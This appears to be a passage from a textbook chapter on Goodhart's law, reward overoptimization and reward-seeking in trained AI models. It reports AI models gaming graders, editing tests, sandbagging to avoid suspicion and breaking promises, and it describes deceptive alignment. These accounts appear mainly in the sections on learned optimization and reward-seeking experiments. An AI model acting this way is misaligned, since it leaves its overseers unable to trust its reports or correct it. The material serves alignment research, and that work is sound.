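A more direct approach is to replace the average with the worst case. Worst-group training, introduced earlier as a remedy for distribution shift, does this for groups of examples. Even if the groups are routine scenes and hazards, it may not choose model B when it uses the imitation loss. Suppose routine scenes are the worst group for both models because human drivers are hard to predict exactly, and the loss on them is 3.000 for A and 3.001 for B. Worst-group training then chooses A again. Minimizing the average loss over the worst 1% of scenes has the same weakness, since the highest losses may come from drivers who swerved for no visible reason.

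The comparison works better if we measure each group's loss from the lowest value any model could achieve. If that value is 2.999 for routine scenes and 0 for hazards, A's largest excess over it is 0.693 and B's is 0.010, so B ranks higher. Nobody knows these lowest values for real driving. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua instead set a separate threshold for each requirement, including one for collisions in hazards.

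Testing hazards separately also takes far fewer tests. If a model handles 300 random hazards without a crash, the rule of three limits its crash rate in hazards to about 1%. If hazards occur once in 100,000 scenes, they then cause at most about one crash in ten million scenes. Establishing the same limit on ordinary scenes would take 30 million tests without a crash. The calculation requires a good estimate of how often hazards occur, and it leaves out any kind of hazard that nobody thought to include.

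## What happens when a flawed measure is optimized harder

Training selects for high scores, so it tends to favour models whose scores are inflated by errors in the measure. These errors do more damage than they would if they were as likely to count against the chosen model as in its favour. This selection effect is one reason for *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

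### The best of a thousand answers

Suppose a chatbot writes many answers to a question and a program keeps the one with the highest score, where

score = value + error

Value and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 4.6. A formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the part of a score that is real. When both means are zero, it is

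E[value | score = s] = s × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

The fraction here is one half, so the winner's expected value is about 2.3, and the other 2.3 of its score is error. The bias comes from picking the highest score, since the errors average zero across all the answers and no single score is biased. This effect is known as the *optimizer's curse*, and *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) connects it to Goodhart's law. The same selection effect explains why the coin-tossing model that labelled ten photographs correctly won.

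The highest-scoring of a million answers has an average score of 6.9, of which 3.4 is error. The score is now more misleading, but the answer is also better, with an expected value of 3.4. When errors are normally distributed, selecting from more answers keeps improving the result, though by less than the score rises.

Now suppose the size of the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x ≥ 1, and the error is equally likely to be positive or negative. Seven errors in eight are still between 1 and 2 in size, but one in a million is larger than 100. This distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than exponentially as x grows.

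| Answers to choose from | Winner's expected value, normal error | Winner's expected value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.045 |

A normally distributed error of 8 is so improbable that the highest scores come from good answers that also had some luck. With the heavy tail, a very high score most likely comes from one very large error. Such an error is unrelated to the answer's value, so the expected value of the top-scoring answer falls back towards the average of zero.

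### What the theorems assume

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved several results of this kind. They model the measure as the goal plus an independent error, and study how the correlation between goal and measure changes among the top-scoring fraction α of candidates as α shrinks. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if the correlation falls to zero, and *strong* if it becomes negative.

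| Goal | Error | What happens under ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The correlation falls to zero very slowly, and the goal keeps improving |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal improves, then stays level |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal improves, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The correlation approaches 1 |
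| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The correlation eventually becomes negative |

In the third row, the winner under strict selection is no worse than a candidate picked at random, so strict selection does harm only compared with milder selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang get a result worse than a random pick by dropping the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. In their last theorem, the error averages zero at every level of the goal but has thicker tails where the goal is worse, and the expected goal falls without limit as selection gets stricter.

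As a rule of thumb, they also suggest that if the goal and the measure have a correlation of ρ, selecting more strictly than the top √(1/ρ² − 1) fraction of candidates may be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.9, that fraction is just under half. The rule seems far too cautious for some distributions. In their own example with two power laws, it would have set the limit at one candidate in 256, but harm began only at about one in four million.

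Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the goal and the error to depend on each other. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal still grows without limit as selection gets stricter. In another of their cases, the error follows a power law and tends to be large where the goal is small, and strict selection drives the goal to its minimum. The goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the tail's thickness alone does not determine the outcome.

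Developers of language models usually limit optimization by penalizing distance from a reference model, such as the model before reinforcement learning. The distance is the *KL divergence*,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = sum over outputs y of π(y) × ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

where π is the trained model and π₀ the reference. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this distance gives no protection if the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed. Take the heavy-tailed error above. An error greater than a million has a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. Raising that probability to one in 100,000 increases the average score by at least 10, while the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. Just keeping the better of two answers has a divergence of 0.19. So a model can earn an enormous average score while staying almost identical to the reference and being no more useful.

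Their reassuring theorem needs more assumptions, namely that value and error are independent and light-tailed, and that value has no upper limit. Weakening the penalty then raises the expected value without limit. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) adds that picking the best of n answers avoids the severe form of the problem for some heavy tails. Those tails are thinner than a power law, so the result does not cover the error in the example above.

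Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, and most of the evidence pointed to light tails. A search for extreme inputs found only strings that a chatbot would almost never write. Using the best of them 1% of the time would have raised the reward by about 0.02, with a divergence of about 13.

Even when the error is light-tailed, selecting for higher scores can lower the average value. In one counterexample, value is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for candidates with a value between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value. But a candidate with a score of 10 almost certainly has a value between −1 and 1 and a large error, because candidates with a value of 10 are far rarer. The average value is about 0.74 among candidates that score above 1, but only about 0.34 among those that score above 3. Still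 stricter selection raises the average again, but only towards 1, although value has no upper limit.

### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Human ratings are expensive, so they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from those labels. The researchers then optimized a chatbot against a proxy and recorded the gold score. They used reinforcement learning and *best-of-n*, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score followed

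best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5 with a gold score of 1.25, and returns to zero at d = 5. The divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which puts the peak at about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

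Proxies with more parameters or more training data remained more reliable under optimization. A larger chatbot gained less from the optimization than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Independent normal errors cannot explain the decline, because with them a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues found light tails, so they also suspect that error and value depend on each other. The gold labels in the experiment matched the goal by definition, but real ratings may not, which would add a source of error that the experiment leaves out.

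*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, although a simple quadratic in d fits about as well. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that true performance need not follow any one curve when a model is optimized against an imperfect proxy. Other researchers have identified conditions under which it improves steadily, declines immediately, or declines and then recovers.

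The most useful extension concerns how much preference data a developer needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the values of different answers are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. They prove that with M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, no method can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Beyond a K of about ln(pM), further optimization can add little and may do harm. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the second limit by just 37%.

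In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxies, log M without the square root fitted about as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. The experiments have not yet tested the law with human ratings or by training a chatbot on the proxy.

### An argument for limiting optimization

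Maier and colleagues use the theorems about tails to make a general argument for caution. They first describe the *objective satisfaction assumption*, the common belief that training produces a model that minimizes the expected loss. They argue that limited model classes, finite data and imperfect search, the three sources of excess risk described earlier, almost always prevent training from achieving this.

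A general-purpose system surely won't reach the minimum loss, because that minimum is set by the best function conceivable. (A small problem can be an exception, since a short program can compute parity without error.) But missing the minimum can be harmless, depending on which options the error favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score, which makes every score wrong but still ranks the answers correctly. A small error can also matter more than its size suggests. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a bad answer with a mediocre score can stall training near that answer, even when other answers score higher.

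Maier and colleagues then argue that even perfect training would not be enough, because nobody can write down everything developers want. The argument is convincing for an assistant that should be truthful, fair and helpful, but less so for narrow tasks such as proving a given theorem, where a proof checker can capture the whole goal.

The argument is weakest where it moves from an inevitable gap to a harmful one. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions. They think a heavy-tailed error is likely because the proxy leaves so many dimensions of human preference unconstrained, and the error can grow along any of them. But having many dimensions does not establish heavy tails, because the sum of many small, independent errors tends towards a normal distribution, which has light tails.

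The tail of the error, meaning the difference between score and goal, also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The model with the lowest loss has both the highest exp(−loss), the score Maier and colleagues suggest, and the highest 1/loss, so training could select the same model on either scale. But if the loss is never negative, exp(−loss) cannot exceed 1, while 1/loss has no upper limit, so the error would have different tails. With exp(−loss), the error can be hugely positive only if the goal is hugely negative. It is a serious possibility that some models score well and are still disastrous, but showing this takes evidence about models, which a theorem about independent errors does not provide.

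Heavy tails have not been shown, but this objection does not make strong optimization safe, because harm does not require them. Gao and colleagues found harm in reward models without showing that the tails were heavy, and Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which harm occurs with light tails.

Finally, Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can find the turning point in advance, because finding it would require writing down the true goal, which nobody can do. But developers can often judge samples of a model's work without a formula for the goal. They can watch for the point where careful human ratings stop improving, and the best-of-n curve shows that such a peak is sometimes predictable. Watching ratings fails when the raters miss the harm, as with the fake image in front of the diamond, or when the harm is irreversible. Maier and colleagues expect irreversible harm, because they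 think strongly optimized agents would come to resist human control.

They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization, which developers could impose by stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity. But if nobody can locate the turning point, developers won't know where to set the limit, and even leaving a safety margin requires at least a rough idea of where the danger begins. The right limit would also change, since better data can make more optimization safe.

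### Catastrophe without heavy tails

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion using a model that rules out heavy tails, because the true reward always lies between −1 and 1. An agent that knows its environment picks the policy with the best expected outcome according to a fixed proxy. They call the agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†. The threshold lies between the result of acting without any information, which they regard as useless but benign, and the much worse result of skilfully pursuing an unrelated goal.

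One example is a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which an incompetent agent could not do.

Their main theorem says that avoiding catastrophe requires the proxy to contain at least

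(1/p) × KL(V† ‖ v)

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. The number v is slightly above the average result of pursuing an unrelated goal. The second factor is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and v. If V† is 0.5 and v is 0.001, this factor is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. That is only half a gigabyte, but a comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so it would take at least 4 billion comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect much larger requirements, because they think that specifying even one safe outcome might take terabytes.

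The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about a nearly identical one. Human preferences are not independent in this way. A second theorem assumes that the agent generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and p then refers to the group that is easiest to reach. Marklund and colleagues argue that p could still be tiny. But if one group were "the grid runs much as it does today", a capable agent could probably reach it most of the time, and the bound would shrink to a few bits. A bound that weak would not show that specifying a safe objective is infeasible, though the agent could still be unsafe.

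They also prove what they call *Goldilocks' Law*. Unless all uninformed policies are equally good, some proxy combined with some limited amount of optimization does better than acting without information, however few bits the designer can provide. The theorem does not provide a method for finding that amount or guarantee a large gain. They state more exactly than Maier and colleagues when strong optimization is catastrophic, but the result applies to an agent that actively maximizes a fixed proxy. They leave open whether a trained model with frozen parameters behaves like such an agent.

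### Brakes and what they cost

*Early stopping* ends training before the proxy score reaches its maximum, ideally when a more trustworthy measure stops improving. It gives up any real progress that further training would have brought, which can be considerable if the proxy was good. It also works only if the unwanted behaviour appears later than the wanted skill. That was often true of models trained on insecure code, but not of those trained on reckless medical advice.

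A *reference-model penalty* subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the score during training. It discourages answers that the reference model rarely writes, however good they are. If the reference model writes some answer once in a trillion attempts, a model that always gives that answer has a divergence of about 28 nats, whether the answer is a brilliant proof or a trick that fools the grader. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as early stopping would, but did not improve it at any given divergence. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

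Developers can also cap the score, which removes its heavy upper tail. But Kwa and colleagues point out that real profits from trading stocks are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

*Quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the options a reference model would produce, instead of taking the highest-scoring one. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference model, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference model's, however wrong the score is. If the reference model does something disastrous once in ten million attempts, quantilization with q = 1% does so at most once in 100,000.

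In the example with normal errors, picking from the top 1% gives an expected value of about 1.9, compared with 3.4 for the best of a million. With the heavy-tailed error, it gives about 1, compared with 0.045. Choosing q, the fraction to pick from, means weighing the loss of value when errors are normal against the protection when they are heavy-tailed. A theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* also covers this kind of selection above a threshold, and it implies that the protection disappears as q shrinks towards zero.

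Quantilization cannot produce anything that practically never occurs under the reference, such as a cure that no human researcher would think of. The guarantee also weakens quickly if an agent quantilizes each step separately. With q = 1/2 at each of 100 steps, some sequence of actions could become 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as under the reference, so the guarantee is useful for long tasks only if the agent samples and ranks whole plans.

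## What a model selected for low loss comes to pursue

Early stopping and quantilization limit how strongly developers select for a score, but they leave open what the selected model itself pursues. SGD works by selecting models for low loss, but whether a trained model *aims* at low loss depends on what goes on inside it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in because someone chose a shape that does so, but nothing inside the cap pursues that result. The cow detector is probably similar, in that SGD selected it for making few errors but all it does is turn photographs into labels.

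### Outer, inner and deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues define an *optimizer* as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well by an objective represented inside it. SGD is an optimizer because it searches through parameter settings, and so is a chess program that compares possible moves. A network trained by SGD may also be one, because planning is a good way to solve many training tasks. They call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word they use as the opposite of *meta*. Its own objective is the *mesa-objective*, and the loss or reward that SGD uses is the *base objective*. Developers write only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good results in training.

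*Outer alignment* means making the base objective match what the programmers intend, so a failure of outer alignment is a misspecification gap. *Inner alignment* means making the mesa-objective match the base objective. A failure of inner alignment can stay hidden while conditions resemble those of training, then show up as part of the shift gap when conditions change.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward in every training maze. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent that learned the intended objective goes to a door, while a *pseudo-aligned* agent, which learned to reach red things, skilfully finds its way to a red object. The CoinRun experiment later produced this kind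 of failure in a real network.

Hubinger and colleagues also use biological evolution as an illustration. Evolution selects organisms for spreading their genes, but few people care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. The paper offers this as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, a proof that a selected system can pursue something other than what it was selected for. It is not evidence of how often SGD produces such a system.

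*Risks from Learned Optimization* treats deceptive alignment as the most worrying form of pseudo-alignment. A deceptively aligned agent understands the base objective but pursues it only as a means to something else. For this strategy to make sense, the agent's goal must concern outcomes beyond the next change to its parameters, and the agent must know that training is selecting it by some objective and expect that selection to end. Suppose the maze agent wants red objects and knows that developers will retrain any agent that ignores doors. It goes to the doors until training is over. Adding blue doors to the training mazes would correct an agent that simply likes red, but the deceptive agent would go to the blue doors too and keep its goal.

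These definitions require a search and an explicit objective inside the network, but Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent goal. The definitions are harder to apply to language models because much of their planning happens in written reasoning and their aims seem to vary with context. Under a looser test that avoids this problem, a model pursues someone's approval, for example, to the extent that it would behave differently if it came to believe that this person approved of something else.

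### Whether reward becomes the goal

Some prominent arguments about AI risk used to assume, almost by definition, that an agent trained by reinforcement learning would try to get reward. Critics replied by looking at what the reward does in the algorithm. In the simplest version, the model produces an output y, the grader gives it a reward r, and the training program changes the parameters w by

w ← w + η r ∇ ln π_w(y)

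where π_w(y) is the probability the model gave to y and η is the step size. The reward is a number in this formula, and in most training setups the model never observes it. It determines how far the parameters move, and the change strengthens whatever computation made y likely.

*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a definition of such a computation, called a *cognitive pattern*, and an example. A robot rewarded for clearing rubbish might acquire the pattern "if something in the middle of the view looks like rubbish, grab it". Reward shapes this pattern, but the pattern does not refer to reward. The critics conclude that a loss shapes a model but does not automatically become the model's goal. This reasoning underlies the view described earlier that a loss is a teaching tool and need not express what developers want.

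Reward-seeking doesn't follow from the algorithm, as the critics say, but reasoning about the grader is a computation that rewards can strengthen like any other. Suppose a coding agent's reasoning includes "the tests probably check only these three inputs", and it then writes a program that handles only those inputs and passes. The update strengthens that reasoning along with the tendency to write such programs. Internet text also contains a great deal about benchmarks, graders and reward functions, so models trained on it don't have to discover the idea for themselves.

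Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, accept the critics' distinction. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. An agent that earns high rewards through good habits alone doesn't count. They also build on a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who trained a model on documents about what reward models prefer and found that it then acted in line with those preferences. Researchers can therefore produce such a tendency deliberately, but experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training produces it too.

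### Four agents with the same training score

Suppose the railway company trains an agent to write its signalling software. A grader runs tests on each program and reads the agent's report on it. Agents with quite different aims could earn the same scores.

| What the agent pursues | During training | If a faulty program would pass the tests | Once grading has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that works as the company intends | Writes good programs | Fixes or reports the fault | Writes good programs |
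| Something that went along with good programs, such as few complaints from drivers | Writes good programs | Fixes the fault if drivers would notice it | May make complaining harder |
| The grader's approval | Writes good programs | Submits the program if that is easier | Unclear, since there is no approval to win |
| Another goal, which retraining might remove | Writes good programs | Does whatever looks safest for that goal | Pursues the other goal |

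The philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew similar distinctions between agents in a 2023 report and called the last kind *schemers*. Højmark and colleagues call the agent in the third row a *terminal* reward-seeker because it wants approval for its own sake. The schemer is an *instrumental* reward-seeker, which wants approval as a means to something else.

The scores are equal only if the grader makes no mistakes. If some faulty programs pass the tests, or the grader marks down an agent for admitting a fault, an agent that does whatever the grader rewards will score higher than one that does what the company intended. The human simulator could outscore the honest reporter in the same way in the thought experiment about the diamond.

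More varied training data help much less here than they did in CoinRun, because an agent that correctly predicts what the grader wants will also get every new case right. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the training process has no way to penalize such an agent's strategy. They expect tests of alignment to have the same weakness, because tests are graded too. And if a developer trains against a bad behaviour, a reward-seeker may learn only that this grader penalizes it in this setting.

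### The argument from counting

If the score doesn't determine which of these agents training produces, something else must. Carlsmith examined one argument based on counting goals. Almost any ambitious long-term goal gives a capable agent a reason to comply during training, because developers would retrain an agent that refused. This is true whether the agent wants as many paperclips as possible or wants the world's hard drives filled with prime numbers. Far fewer goals amount to wanting what the developers intended. If training settles on one of the goals that score equally well, it therefore seems more likely to be some other ambitious goal than one the developers intended.

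Carlsmith thought the number of possible goals deserved some weight, though he didn't assume that every goal is equally likely. He put the probability of scheming at roughly 25% for models that pursue goals, are capable enough to scheme and are trained with ordinary methods.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalize at all. For example, there are about 10^30 ways to label 100 new photographs "cow" or "no cow", and only about 167,000 of them contain three mistakes or fewer. If training chose at random among all the functions that fit the training photographs, a network would have about one chance in 10^25 of doing that well, but networks routinely do.

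Defenders of the argument can accept this and weight each goal by how strongly training favours it, as the earlier account of parameter space does for functions. But the argument then loses most of its appeal. A single strongly favoured goal can outweigh a trillion others, so we learn little from counting goals until we know what training favours.

Belrose and Pope also argue that an agent's goals are a summary of its many learned ways of behaving, rather than a separate slot in the network that training could fill with paperclips or honesty while leaving everything else the same. This fits present language models fairly well, because their behaviour varies so much with context. It is less reassuring about agents that work for weeks on one project, because a stable goal would help them finish, so training may favour having one.

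### The argument from simplicity

Another argument is that the missing weights could come from a bias towards goals with short descriptions. A schemer or a reward-seeker can have a very short goal and work out from it how to behave in each situation. The intended goal seems to need much more detail, so this bias would make it less likely.

Carlsmith thought the saving was probably small. A schemer has to know what the developers want in order to imitate it, so its network must contain a representation of the intended goal anyway. It then differs from an agent that pursues that goal mainly in which concept its motivation refers to. Picking out one concept among a million takes about 20 bits, which is very little in a network with billions of parameters. Scheming also takes extra computation, because the agent has to keep working out why compliance serves its real goal, while an agent that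 simply wants to do the task can use that computation on the task.

If training halved the weight of a goal for each extra bit, as the code in the description-length bound does, even 20 bits would change the weight by a factor of about a million, which could be decisive. Nobody has shown that SGD penalizes complexity that heavily. The earlier objection that simplicity depends on what a model has already learned also applies. The arguments from counting and simplicity are reasons to take schemers and reward-seekers seriously, but I don't see how either could yield a probability without measurements on actual models.

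### Signs of reward-seeking in recent models

Some of the evidence comes from what models write while they reason. Højmark and colleagues collect several cases from developers' reports. Early training snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adapted their answers to it. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

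A model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, so its written reasoning is incomplete evidence. Anthropic also monitored the internal activations of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, the monitor found signs that the model was representing a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. For Claude Fable 5, researchers pushed the activations away from the grader representation, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is stronger evidence than a transcript because it suggests the representation was helping the model earn reward.

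None of this reveals what a model would do if the grader and the developers wanted different things.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI designed an experiment to test whether a model follows the grader's preferences or the user's when the two differ. Stating both preferences in the prompt can fail, because capable models often recognize this as a test. One model in their trials reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

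They therefore change the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on *synthetic documents*, which are invented texts, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, from a world where some claim is true. About 4,600 documents, or ten million tokens, describe each claim. The documents never show an AI acting on the claim, because the model might then simply imitate that AI.

Teaching the model a single new belief would not be enough to show whom it is trying to please, as OpenAI also points out in its account of the method. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain programming style and then adopts it, it might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users like the style too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured one style, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. So the researchers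 train two copies of the model on documents that always describe two authorities with opposite preferences. One copy learns that the grader prefers style A and the users prefer style B, and the other learns the reverse.

The styles are matters of taste in the programming language Python, such as single or double quotation marks. If R is the share of a copy's programs in style A, the researchers compute

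gap = logit(R when the grader prefers A) − logit(R when the grader prefers B)

where logit(R) = ln(R/(1 − R)). A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of about zero, and a model that sides with the grader has a positive one. Besides the grader and the users, the authorities are OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that ought to matter little to a programmer's assistant, an invented European law on code clarity.

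To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. They then tested whether the gaps identified the right authority. They did on nearly all the tests for two of the versions. The version trained to please users favoured them on short programming tasks but slightly favoured the grader on the other three sets of tasks. The researchers think this is because the original model already favoured the grader and training instilled the new preference less well in this version. That is plausible, but it also means that a leaning towards the grader in this model is hard to interpret without comparing it with the original.

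### Promises and false reports

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run trained for capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints differ from the o3 that the public used. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of authorities, every style and both directions.

Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint, whichever authority the grader was compared with. The gap between two other authorities changed much less, so further training did not just make the model more responsive to authorities in general. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

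Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, a supervisor asks the agent to promise not to use a certain file-editing tool. The agent must then either break the promise or leave the programming task unfinished. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Others learned the reverse. The table shows how often they broke the promise, in about 300 attempts each.

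| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. In one transcript, the model at the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a serious failure, then reasoned that its work is usually graded on whether the tests pass. It made the promise and broke it. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

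The late checkpoint broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore changed little, and nearly all of the effect came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. This fits the idea that the model already expected graders to care about finished tasks. The 9% is also not very reassuring, because a company that tested only the copy with that rate would see a fairly honest model, even though the same checkpoint breaks most of its promises when it believes something different about the grader.

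At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents brought the rate well below its starting level. The researchers suspect this happened because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. Comparing the two copies is therefore more informative than looking at either figure alone.

The same copies then took a test in which the agent faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The difference between the two beliefs was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

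### Models trained to cheat on tests

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting the grader, for example by editing the tests a program has to pass. A model could learn this as a narrow trick, without learning to pursue what graders like more generally. To test whether this had happened, Højmark and colleagues applied their method to two models that had learned to edit test files when Redwood Research trained them on programming tasks with hackable tests.

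On short programming tasks that offered two ways of building a list, the two copies of the original gpt-oss-120b differed by 33 percentage points in how often they used the grader's preferred style. For the version trained to cheat, the difference was 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the difference rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b picked up reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly.

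The documents never mentioned editing test files, so learning to edit them can't alone explain why the models that cheated gave more weight to the grader's preferences about lists. The result for Kimi is harder to compare because the documents were all about OpenAI, whose leadership has no special authority over another company's model.

### What the experiment leaves open

The results are evidence of reward-seeking but not of scheming, because the method can't distinguish a terminal reward-seeker from an instrumental one. Both do what they believe the grader rewards while someone is grading, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count them together. But the difference between them is what matters most for safety. A terminal reward-seeker, which likes approval, might behave oddly when nobody is grading, whereas an instrumental one, a schemer, would be waiting for that moment.

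Siding with the grader also doesn't always mean knowingly defying the developers. In another published transcript, the model recalled which quotation marks the grader prefers and used them, but never recalled that the leadership preferred the others. If programming tasks mainly make a model think of graders, it may follow the grader because it has forgotten about everyone else. The researchers checked several explanations of this sort, including that later checkpoints reason for longer and so have more chances to remember the documents, but none accounted for the trend. In the transcript about the broken promise, the model also did remember what both the grader and the leadership wanted.

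Højmark and colleagues name further limits. The upward trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short and simple. An untested authority, such as OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, might influence the models even more. Fine-tuning on 20 million tokens might also change a model in unintended ways. Differences in how convincing the documents are could bias the comparison between authorities, though they can't easily explain a change between checkpoints trained on the same documents. A more capable model might also detect that the beliefs were implanted.

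They had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model is ambiguous. In one replication, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may not have become a reward-seeker, which would mean that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this result. Or the documents may never have changed the model's behaviour enough to reveal anything. The replication was a project for a training course, and it should lower confidence that the o3 trend is general, but only a little.

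### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking may depend on the variety of the training tasks, a possibility that *Physics of RL* examines with a mathematical toy model. Puria (2026) summarizes the framework in *Puria's Shortform*. In the model, the AI can act on several motivations in each domain, each leading to behaviours with some expected reward. When a behaviour is well rewarded, the AI becomes more skilled at it, and the motivation behind it grows stronger at the expense of the others. The effect carries over more strongly to domains that are more similar.

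In this model, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, and enough extra diversity can make up for reward-seeking being rarer at the start. When diversity and initial rarity are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where reward-seeking becomes dominant and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line.

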